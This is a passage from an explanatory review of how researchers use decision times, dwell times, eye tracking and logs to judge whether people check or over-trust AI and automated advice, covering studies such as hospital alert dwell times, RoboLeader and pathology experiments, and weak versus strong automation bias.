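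In the alien-medicine puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues created time pressure with two on-screen timers, one for the time left overall and one for the current puzzle. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it after giving their own answer, some had no AI, and the rest got a random mixture. In the second experiment, each participant worked either with or without time pressure throughout. Under pressure, people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle over-relied on it more and answered faster than the other groups. Swaroop and colleagues didn't find this difference among participants who weren't under pressure.

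In the same experiment, people without time pressure answered faster and relied too heavily on the recommendation when they saw it with only some of their puzzles, compared with people who saw it every time. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It wasn't significant under time pressure. Two studies with the same AI and the same puzzles could record different decision times only because participants in one saw the recommendation more often.

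Giving everyone the same time limit, or none, prevents differences in time pressure from being mistaken for differences in trust. Switching the timer on and off for the same person is less reliable. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Their behaviour changed when they first came under time pressure, then stayed fairly stable even without the timer. A person's answers without a timer may therefore still be hurried if they faced one earlier. Assigning different people to each condition avoids this problem.

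A deadline experiment can't show what a fast answer means when people choose their own pace. Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, distinguish the two kinds of evidence. In their review, making people decide quickly generally increased cooperation. But in pooled data from 1,454 people who took as long as they liked, the fast decisions were the extreme ones, both selfish and cooperative. So even if hurried people accept more wrong recommendations, an unhurried person who accepts one quickly is not necessarily careless and may have felt no conflict.

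Deadlines also create a problem because some people miss them. Evans and Rand explain that excluding these people can bias the sample, since they may differ from those who answered in time. Including them dilutes the effect of the deadline. Two studies they review solved this by letting participants practise with the interface first.

### Workload and message length

Workload can lengthen or shorten decision time. Suppose the supervisor is on a busy stretch of road and opens RoboLeader's message three seconds later than usual because she is searching a camera feed. She then spends three seconds less on the map to catch up. Her decision time is unchanged, but she has evaluated the detour less. If she had evaluated it as usual, she would have been three seconds slower and looked distrustful. People may also accept more recommendations when they are busy, as Ranes and colleagues' aviators did.

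The best control is to give the operator the same other tasks whenever a suggestion appears, or to assign light and heavy workloads at random so that they don't coincide with one type of advice. The software should also record when she opens the message, to distinguish late noticing from slow judgement. In Wright and colleagues' convoy task, the competing work paused only after the volunteer acknowledged the suggestion, so the time before acknowledgement still depended on how busy she was.

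Message length matters more as systems give longer explanations. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, which is longer than many of the decision times in this research. Subtracting ten seconds from everyone's time wouldn't fix this, because an operator who trusts the system might read only the recommendation, while a doubtful one reads every word. The subtraction would then take too much from the first operator's time. How much each operator reads also depends partly on trust, so a researcher might want to keep that difference in the measure.

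Using messages of equal length in every condition removes the difference in reading load. To test whether an explanation makes people more careful, researchers could show a comparison group the same recommendation with equally long but uninformative text, such as the time and the vehicle's position. Any remaining difference in decision time would come from the content. Researchers could also start timing when the person presses a key to show that she has finished reading, but she may already have decided by then.

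### Confidence in one's own answer

In Dechant and colleagues' tweet-rating task, people's confidence in their own decisions predicted their speed better than their trust in the AI did. Kovach and colleagues' experiment suggests that confidence can also make people use advice less. At the end of the experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they had been in their first estimates and how accurate they thought the AI was. Kovach and colleagues compared these ratings with the weight each person gave to advice that contradicted them. A weight of 0 meant that the person kept their own estimate, and a weight of 1 meant that they adopted the probability they thought the recommendation implied.

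People gave the advice an average weight of 0.34. A person who was 20 points more confident than another, but thought the AI equally accurate, gave the advice about 0.06 less weight. A person who thought the AI 20 points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more.

These results concern the weight people give to advice, not decision time, but together with the tweet experiment they suggest a problem for the standard reading. A confident person may answer quickly because she trusts her own judgment, has already decided and doesn't intend to use the advice. She quickly rejects the AI's recommendation if it differs from her answer and quickly accepts it if it matches, which makes her look like someone who trusts the AI.

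To separate confidence from trust, researchers need people to rate their confidence in each case before the advice appears. A later rating can reflect the advice, the time spent or the struggle to answer. An average for the whole session, like the one in Kovach and colleagues' survey, can identify people who are generally confident but not the cases they were sure about. With a rating for each case, researchers can include both confidence and trust in a statistical model and test whether trust still predicts decision time. Confidence and trust are easier to tell apart within one person's answers than between people, because a person's confidence may vary from case to case while her trust in the system stays the same.

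### The effort of giving an answer

Decision time also includes the time taken to enter the answer, and some answers take more steps to enter than others. In the face experiment, participants who kept their first estimate only had to close the AI's message and submit again, while those who revised it also had to move a slider.

The median first estimate came 4 seconds into the round and the median final estimate came at 7 seconds. That leaves roughly three seconds to read and close the message, reconsider, adjust the slider if necessary, and submit. If moving the slider took one second, that would be about a third of the interval. A person who trusted the AI and moved her estimate from 10% to 60% would then be slower than a person who dismissed the message and resubmitted the same number, so the standard reading of fast answers as trust and slow answers as distrust would misclassify both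 people.

A larger revision may take longer because the slider has further to go, because the advice conflicted more with the person's own view, or because the person thought about it longer and found better reasons to change. The size of the revision and the time it took aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, so such a pattern doesn't show that giving people more time would make them revise more.

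Outside the laboratory, too, one answer can take more work to enter than another. If a hospital's software lets a doctor accept a recommendation with one click but makes her type a reason for rejecting it, her rejections will be slower even when she spots the error immediately. She may also accept some recommendations she doubts, just to avoid the typing.

A researcher can remove most of this difference by making every answer require the same action. In a two-choice task, the "accept" and "reject" buttons can be the same size and the same distance from the cursor. In the face task, the slider could go blank after the advice, so that everyone would have to set it again even to repeat an estimate. Kovach and colleagues used a slider with no preset value for the first estimate, to avoid influencing it. Where the actions have to differ, the researcher can time each person performing them without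 making a decision, for instance by asking them to move the slider to a stated number.

### The system's own delay

An AI system may take anywhere from a fraction of a second to minutes to produce advice. If timing starts when the operator requests the advice, her measured decision time includes this delay. Starting the timer when the advice appears avoids that error but leaves out any thinking she does while waiting.

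Decision time measured from the arrival of the advice depends partly on how long the advice takes to appear. Suppose a radiologist needs three seconds to judge an X-ray and one more to compare her view with the AI's. If the advice arrives with the image, she answers four seconds after it. If the advice arrives two seconds after the image, she has already started judging the X-ray and answers two seconds after the advice. She appears twice as fast with the slower system, although she worked for four seconds in both cases. Keeping the delay the same in all conditions removes this difference. If the delays have to vary, the software can hide the image until the advice is ready.

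A delay in giving advice can also change how much people trust it, and so affect their decision time. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In the third, participants imagined they were sales officers and read predictions that had supposedly come from either a colleague or an algorithm. The text described some predictions as immediate and others as coming "after a long pause". On a seven-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the colleague's slow predictions 4.85 and the fast ones 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions lower than its fast ones, but the difference was much smaller (4.69 and 4.91).

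Efendić and colleagues explain the reversal by how difficult people think the task is. People took a long pause as a sign of effort from both the colleague and the algorithm. Most thought predicting sales was difficult for a human but easy for an algorithm. They therefore took the colleague's effort as a sign of a better prediction, while the algorithm's apparent effort was unrelated to how accurate they judged it to be. In two further studies of 100 people each, participants learned that some predictions were difficult because little information was available. For these, they judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones. Neither study found a significant overall effect of speed for algorithms.

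Experience with a slow algorithm seems to make the effect larger. In the fifth study, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, and each person read about either a fast algorithm or a slow one. The fast algorithm's advantage grew from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 on the last. However, participants in these studies only read about the delays.

New York University's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment by the university's Tan and Nov, presented in 2026. They gave 240 participants writing and advice tasks to complete with a chatbot that answered after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants who got answers in 2 seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many of those who waited longer believed the pause meant the system was "thinking".

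This seems to contradict the earlier result for algorithms, but the tasks were different. People may see drafting text or weighing a decision as difficult for a machine, and according to Efendić and colleagues' own account, a pause then counts in the machine's favour. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, such as whether people really had to wait. Participants' behaviour in Tan and Nov's experiment also didn't follow their ratings, since they prompted the chatbot and copied its text about as much at every speed. A delay that improves people's opinion of the advice may therefore not change how they use it.

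Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* that an AI's speed determines how people fail when it is wrong. In virtual reality, 17 people watched the view from a drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. A marker over each object turned red or blue to show the AI's verdict. The fast AI gave its verdict immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the fast AI was wrong, people answered correctly in 50.2% of trials, compared with 61.1% for the slow AI. Baker and colleagues attribute the result for the fast AI to "blind compliance" and the result for the slow AI to hesitation caused by conflict.

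The accuracies don't fully support those labels. In a task with two answers, people who blindly followed the AI would never be correct when it was wrong, yet these people were correct in about half of those trials. Some may have made fewer errors with the slow AI because they answered before its wrong advice appeared. Each person did about 150 trials with each AI, so the slow one would have been wrong in only about 15 of them. Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers into millions of simulated team decisions, but those answers all came from the same 17 people.

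The two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either. If people noticed that the fast AI was less accurate, they should have followed it less, which would have hidden part of any effect of speed. Workload is another possible cause. Baker and colleagues describe visibility as equally poor in every block, but elsewhere in the paper they describe blocks alternating between low and high workload.

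A clearer test would keep the workload the same and use four systems, one fast and one slow at each of two levels of accuracy. The software would record when each verdict appeared and when the person answered. The researcher could then exclude answers given before the verdict appeared, and compare how long people took to accept or reject the remaining verdicts with how long people took to judge the same objects without an AI.

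## What shows that an operator checked the advice

A very short decision time can show that an operator didn't read the evidence before answering, but an operator who takes longer may not have read it either. Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation on each claim. The only evidence is a 300-word letter from the patient's doctor, which opens together with the recommendation. Nobody can read 300 words in 4 seconds, so a reviewer who answers that quickly hasn't read the letter, whether or not she trusts the machine. If she takes 90 seconds, she may have read it carefully or spent most of the time on the phone.

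### Why short times are better evidence than long ones

To conclude from a short decision time that a reviewer didn't read a letter, a researcher needs to know the minimum reading time. Suppose 20 reviewers read letters of this length and then answer a question about the contents. They take 75 seconds on average, and the fastest one to answer correctly takes 40. The cutoff should be 40 seconds or a little less, because a cutoff of 75 would misclassify many fast readers as not having read the letter.

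Suppose two reviewers each handle 100 claims. Both sometimes skip the letter. In a quarter of those cases, an interruption keeps the claim open for more than 40 seconds anyway.

| | Letter read | Letter skipped, under 40 s | Letter skipped, over 40 s | Letter read, as a share of times over 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 of 70, or 86% |
| Reviewer B | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 of 40, or 50% |

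Whenever either reviewer takes less than 40 seconds, they have skipped the letter. When they take longer, reviewer A has probably read it, but reviewer B is equally likely to have read or skipped it. The researcher can't interpret these longer times without knowing how often each reviewer reads the letters, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

The limit is also useful when only an average time is available. A reviewer who gets through 100 claims in 10 minutes spends an average of 6 seconds on each. She might have read a few letters in full and skipped the rest, but if a letter takes at least 40 seconds to read, she could have read at most 15. In general, the share of cases she could have read is at most her average time divided by the minimum reading time.

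This reasoning fails if she saw the evidence earlier. A reviewer who read all the letters in the morning could enter 100 well-considered answers in 10 minutes that afternoon. A colleague might also have told her what a letter said, or she might have read it in a preview before the software started timing. The minimum time also has to be based on the shortest passage that could settle the case. If the first line of the letter says that the patient has already had the operation, two seconds may be enough to find a good reason to reject the recommendation.

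A short decision time also doesn't show why she skipped the letter. She might trust the machine, be behind with her work, or believe that nothing in the letter could change her answer.

### Alert dwell time in hospitals

Hospital software interrupts doctors with pop-up alerts, for example when they order a drug to which the patient is allergic. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced dwell time, the time from when an alert appears to when the doctor dismisses it, as a measure for evaluating such alerts. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results from a children's hospital, where the median dwell time was 8 seconds and staff answered frequent alerts faster than those that appeared only once (7 seconds versus 11).

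"Dwell time" is a suitably cautious term because it doesn't imply that the doctor was thinking. Schreiber, Gregoire and colleagues (2017) used a less cautious term, *Think time*, in the title of their study of how clinicians behaved after drug-interaction alerts were reduced.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, analysed about 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. They left out drug-interaction alerts, for which they couldn't calculate accurate times, and any alert that stayed open for more than 10 minutes. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. The median times varied with how the clinician responded to the alert.

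| Response | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the alert | 2.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Cancel or exit | 2.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Modify an order | 3.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Type an answer or choose one from a menu | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |

Staff took slightly less time to accept alerts than to cancel them for inpatients, but slightly more for outpatients, so these records show no consistent link between speed and acceptance. Clicking "Accept" could also mean only that the doctor had acknowledged the alert, so it doesn't show that the doctor followed the advice. The article gives an overall median of 2.2 seconds, which is impossible if the medians for inpatients and outpatients are 2.4 and 3.6, so its figures are best treated as approximate.

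Elias and colleagues suggest that a large share of the alerts closed in under 2 seconds were closed out of habit, with little conscious intention. Whether 2 seconds is too short to read an alert depends on its length. A seven-word reminder to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes takes less than 2 seconds to read at four words a second. A 26-word warning that a patient has orders for both a blood thinner and an epidural takes 6.5 seconds at that speed, and more than 3 seconds for someone who reads twice as fast. Staff closed a quarter of the inpatient safety alerts within 2.3 seconds. If those alerts were as long as the epidural warning, nobody read them in full. But a single time limit for all alerts would wrongly count many people who had read the sunglasses reminder as not having read it.

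Safety alerts had a median dwell time of 5.2 seconds, twice that of the other alerts. Elias and colleagues see this as a sign that staff spend more time on alerts that matter clinically, but note that safety alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret, and more likely to require typing or a changed order. They recommend requiring several steps to close critical alerts, which may make people think for longer, but the extra time could equally be spent completing the steps. If a hospital locked the "accept" button for 10 seconds, dwell times would be longer for everyone, including staff who did not use the time to check the advice.

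During the study, Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, which prompted doctors to acknowledge the reading and choose a reason or a plan. The median time spent on it was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds and stayed there. The times don't show whether doctors stopped reading the message or learned where to find the blood pressure and which option to choose.

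People who see more alerts don't always answer them faster. The busiest 5% of staff saw an average of 169 alerts a month and spent 788 seconds on them, or 4.7 seconds each. The average for all staff, calculated from the monthly totals, was 4.8 seconds. The busiest staff may have had different kinds of alerts, and a few very long times can raise an average, so this doesn't rule out an effect of practice. But it counts against the assumption that people who see the most alerts have stopped reading them.

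### When a quick dismissal is reasonable

A practised doctor can recognise a familiar alert without rereading it. Suppose she has prescribed the same two drugs to a patient for six months. The first time the software warned her that they interact, she looked up the risk, ordered a blood test and decided that the benefit was worth it. The same warning now appears at every renewal, and she dismisses it in a second. That decision time doesn't include the checking she did six months earlier.

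Recognising an alert can also lead clinicians to dismiss it without checking whether it matters for the current patient. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician described reading an alert the first time and afterwards remembering only that it wasn't relevant, not which drugs it mentioned. This is sensible for a reminder that is irrelevant to every patient, but dangerous for a warning whose importance depends on the patient. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that clinicians eventually dismiss alerts out of habit, in response to cues on the screen and with little conscious intention. If so, a record that a doctor dismissed an alert is not evidence that she read it and judged it irrelevant.

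However, many overrides are appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) to be appropriate. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

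That 68% doesn't measure how many alerts the providers read. If about two-thirds of the alerts on their screens deserved dismissal, a provider who dismissed everything unread would get the same score. A better test would change the content of a familiar alert without changing its appearance, such as by naming a more dangerous drug in the usual sentence. A doctor who reads the alert should pause or change the order, while one who only recognizes the window should dismiss it as quickly as usual. Some clinicians in the interview study said they had broken their habits after changing roles or making an error, so the same person's result might change from one year to the next.

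### Long times without better answers

If long decision times reliably showed that people had checked the advice, those who took longer should give better answers, at least when the evidence they need is available. Baysari and colleagues tested this with 127 university students who prescribed drugs to fictional patients, using software that raised alerts about some of the prescriptions. The students had to cancel the order if the alert was for a real error and override the alert if it wasn't. All the information they needed was on the screen and on their task sheets. In the first stage, they wrote 60 prescriptions, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them, depending on the group. In the second stage, everyone wrote the same 20 prescriptions and saw the same 10 alerts, half of which were relevant.

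| Alerts in the first stage | Median dwell time in the second stage | Correct responses in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

The students who had seen few alerts took about 5 seconds longer over each one and were no more accurate. Dwell time was also unrelated to whether an individual response was right. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the other students had learned they didn't need to read the alerts, since no one told them when they were wrong. Practice is at least as plausible an explanation. By the second stage, students in the first row had seen about 6 alerts and those in the last row about 48, so the first group may have spent the extra seconds getting used to an unfamiliar window.

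The students' mistakes were mostly incorrect rejections, in which they overrode alerts they should have heeded. Baysari and colleagues report that responses were 4.5 times as likely to be correct when the right response was to override the alert. Since 88% of all responses were correct, this must refer to odds, which works out to about 95% correct for the irrelevant alerts and 81% for the relevant ones. Dwell time didn't distinguish the incorrect rejections from the correct ones. The researchers didn't monitor whether students read the patient details, so a student who took 20 seconds could have spent all of that time on the alert without comparing it with the patient's allergies.

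Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, looked at how long people spend on an AI's explanation. They had 810 volunteers decide whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could answer immediately or ask to see ChatGPT's answer. Those who saw the answer could then ask for its explanation, which was less than four sentences long. ChatGPT was wrong about four of the ten statements. Participants also filled in a questionnaire that scored them from 0 to 12 on vigilance, the tendency to search for information thoroughly before deciding, and on buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others.

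Participants asked for ChatGPT's answer on 30% of the statements and for the explanation on 23%. They took an average of 14.3 seconds to answer after opening the explanation. Each extra point of vigilance added 0.53 seconds, and each extra point of buckpassing subtracted 0.40. Mei and colleagues predicted the direction of both effects, but the effects are small. A person who scored 10 for vigilance would spend about 3 seconds longer than one who scored 4, while the standard deviation of the times was 10.7 seconds. Together, all the personal characteristics in the model, including age and education, explained 2.3% of the variation.

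Mei and colleagues interpret the longer times as more careful scrutiny. But participants who rated their knowledge of nutrition as below average took 4.2 seconds longer than those who rated it above average, as large a difference as that between participants eight points apart in vigilance. Those with below-average ratings may have found the explanations harder to follow, which would lengthen their times without making them more careful. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between decision-making styles, but this is a weak test of scrutiny because participants opened so few of the explanations.

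Reading the explanation is also different from checking the answer, because the explanations were ChatGPT's own arguments for its answers. For some of the wrong answers, Mei and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for arguments that people would use to support them. A reader might notice that an argument was weak and reject the answer, or might be persuaded. On statements where ChatGPT was wrong, participants who looked at its answer were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't. People probably asked for help when they were unsure, which would account for some of this gap, but asking the AI for more information didn't protect them from its mistakes.

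### Recording what operators open and look at

Researchers can observe checking more directly by hiding each piece of evidence behind a click and logging what people open. If the convoy supervisor never opens command's message about the fog, she can't have learned from that message that the fog had lifted. Levy and colleagues had this kind of record for the definitions of their clinical labels.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lyell and colleagues tracked requests for information. In a simulated prescribing system, 120 final-year medical students worked with and without automated advice. On simple cases, wrong advice raised commission errors, in which a person acts on an incorrect prompt, by 65.8% compared with no advice. These errors correspond to incorrect acceptances. Omission errors, in which a person fails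 to act because the system gave no prompt, rose by 33.3%. One reason given for the commission errors was that the students had looked up less of the information that could have verified the advice.

An unopened message is stronger evidence that a supervisor didn't check the advice than an opened one is that she did, just as a short decision time is stronger evidence than a long one. She may open a message and close it without reading it, especially if she knows that her employer counts how many she opens. Timing each window separately helps, because the minimum reading time can then be compared with the time the message was open instead of with the whole decision time. Suppose the message takes at least 3 seconds to read and the supervisor decides in 12. She had enough time to read it, but if it was open for only half a second, she didn't.

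However, hiding the evidence changes the task. A supervisor who would have glanced at a message on her screen may not bother to open it, so the experiment could record less checking than would happen with an ordinary display. Eye tracking avoids this problem because the evidence can stay in view. A camera records where the person is looking, and the researcher measures how often and for how long she looks at each part of the screen.

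Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, investigated why volunteers in the RoboLeader task had accepted wrong suggestions by comparing their eye movements with their answers. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning appeared to reduce complacent behaviour in one group. The other two groups' answers suggested complacency, but their eye movements suggested different causes. Volunteers who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed by it and had difficulty using it to decide.

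A count of incorrect acceptances would not have distinguished the two groups, which need different help. A reminder to check might help the volunteers who saw no reasoning. The overwhelmed volunteers would probably do better with a simpler display, and telling them to look at more of it could make things worse. Wright and colleagues present both explanations as likely, not certain, because eye movements are only indirect evidence of what someone understood.

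People can look at a message without taking it in. A supervisor's eyes may rest on the line about the fog for 2 seconds while she thinks about a figure she has just seen on a camera feed. An eye tracker would record the same thing if she had read and understood the line. Reese, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *When an Alert is Not an Alert*, followed 10 pharmacists through 567 checks of medication orders, combining eye tracking with interviews about what the pharmacists had been thinking. An interview can reveal that someone looked at a warning and missed its meaning, but people also forget what they read, or give a sensible reason that they only thought of afterwards.

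Researchers can also blank the operator's screen at unpredictable moments and ask, "What did command last say about the fog?" A correct answer is good evidence that she took the message in, but a wrong one could mean that she never understood it or has already forgotten it. Asking too often would also change the behaviour under study, because she would start reading messages in order to answer the questions.

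### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how a person treats evidence against the system's advice. In weak automation bias, she follows the advice without consulting contrary evidence that she could easily have checked. In strong automation bias, she follows the advice even though she has attended to that evidence. They consider the weak kind similar to complacency, and negligent when the stakes are high. The strong kind involves deference, in which she treats the system's judgement as more credible than her own because it comes from the system.

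Decision times reveal weak automation bias much better than strong automation bias. A supervisor who accepts a detour in less time than it takes to read command's message hasn't read it, unless she saw it earlier. A decision that shows strong automation bias can take any amount of time. She might study the message for 20 seconds, conclude that the fog has lifted, and still accept the detour because she thinks RoboLeader must know something she doesn't. On the standard reading, her slow answer would indicate distrust, although she trusted RoboLeader more than her own conclusion.

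The outcome alone doesn't distinguish weak bias from strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. Of the pilots who used the automated checklist, 75% complied, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional one. Their bias was weak if they never looked at the instruments and strong if they looked but believed the checklist anyway. A gaze record could have identified the pilots who never looked, but researchers would still need to know whether the others understood what they saw.

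On this account, a failure to check counts as automation bias only if the contradicting evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts didn't have enough time to verify the targets, resulting deaths are cases of wrongful use or malicious misuse rather than automation bias. A decision time of a few seconds may show that nobody examined the evidence, but whoever set the pace of work could be responsible.

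To identify strong automation bias, researchers need evidence that the operator had reached a different view, such as an answer recorded before the advice appears. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts gave up their own assessment for a recommendation that contradicted it. This improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, or about 7% of the 560. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

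One objection is that the experts may have been right to defer. An expert who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the AI do well may reasonably adopt its figure, though she will sometimes be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities warrant, however confident or unsure the person is. Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy but isn't sure. He knows that the AI was trained on data with too few people like her, but he follows its "high risk" label because it has usually been accurate. What he knew about the data gave him good reason not to defer, even though he was unsure of his own judgement.

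The example works because of what the officer knew about the system, but Rosbach and colleagues' experiment classifies decisions by how the estimates turned out. A bad outcome doesn't make a decision biased. If a system is right in nine out of ten disagreements, a person who always switches to its answer will be wrong in the tenth without having trusted it too much. The experts made 29 good changes and 38 bad ones, a difference too small to show that changing their estimates made them worse overall. The changes do show that people adopt a machine's answer after reaching a different one themselves, which is the part of strong automation bias that a sceptic might doubt.

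Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that separates the effect of the AI label from that of the advice. Participants studied another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought this very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already drawn the right conclusion from the evidence, so more checking wouldn't have helped them.

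It is unclear why people usually ignore contrary evidence they have seen. In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people give the machine's information too much weight or neglect what they have just looked at. Tracking people's gaze and information requests can't settle this, because in both cases they look at the evidence and then accept the advice.

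### A record of one decision

The invented record below combines several of these measures. A hospital doctor is choosing the dose of a drug that can build up dangerously in patients with poor kidney function. The software has her enter her own dose before it shows an AI's recommendation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Patient's notes open, without a recommendation |
| 30 s | Doctor's first answer: reduced dose, 70% sure |
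| 31 s | Recommendation appears: full dose |
| 34 s | Doctor opens the latest kidney test |
| 39 s | Doctor closes the kidney test |
| 43 s | Doctor's final answer: full dose |
| Next day | Pharmacist finds that the full dose was too high |

The doctor's decision time, from the recommendation to her final answer, is 12 seconds. That is long enough to read a test result, but she could also have spent all of it talking to a nurse. According to the log of what she opened, the test was on her screen for 5 seconds, which makes that explanation less likely. If doctors need at least 2 seconds to find the relevant figure, she had time to read it.

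She accepted incorrect advice, although her first answer shows that she favoured the correct dose before she saw it. The recommendation, or something she read after it appeared, changed her mind. This looks like strong automation bias, but she may have misread the test and concluded that the patient's kidneys had recovered. The hospital could ask her immediately afterwards what the test showed. If she correctly describes poor kidney function and says she assumed the AI had taken it into account, she knew the contrary evidence and deferred to the AI. If she says the result was normal, she misread it. If she can't remember, the cause remains unknown.

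Whether she should have deferred also depends on earlier cases. Suppose she and the AI had disagreed about 50 previous doses, and the AI had been right about 40 of them. Switching to its answer would usually have been a good policy, unless she had reason to think it did badly on patients with kidney disease. If it had been right about only 15, she should have kept her own answer.

Suppose the record were the same except that she never opened the kidney test. She may still have known about the patient's kidneys when she accepted the dose. The notes she read in the first 30 seconds might have mentioned poor kidney function, which would explain why she first chose a reduced dose. In that case she already knew the evidence against the recommendation when it appeared, and her bias would be strong even though she had opened nothing.
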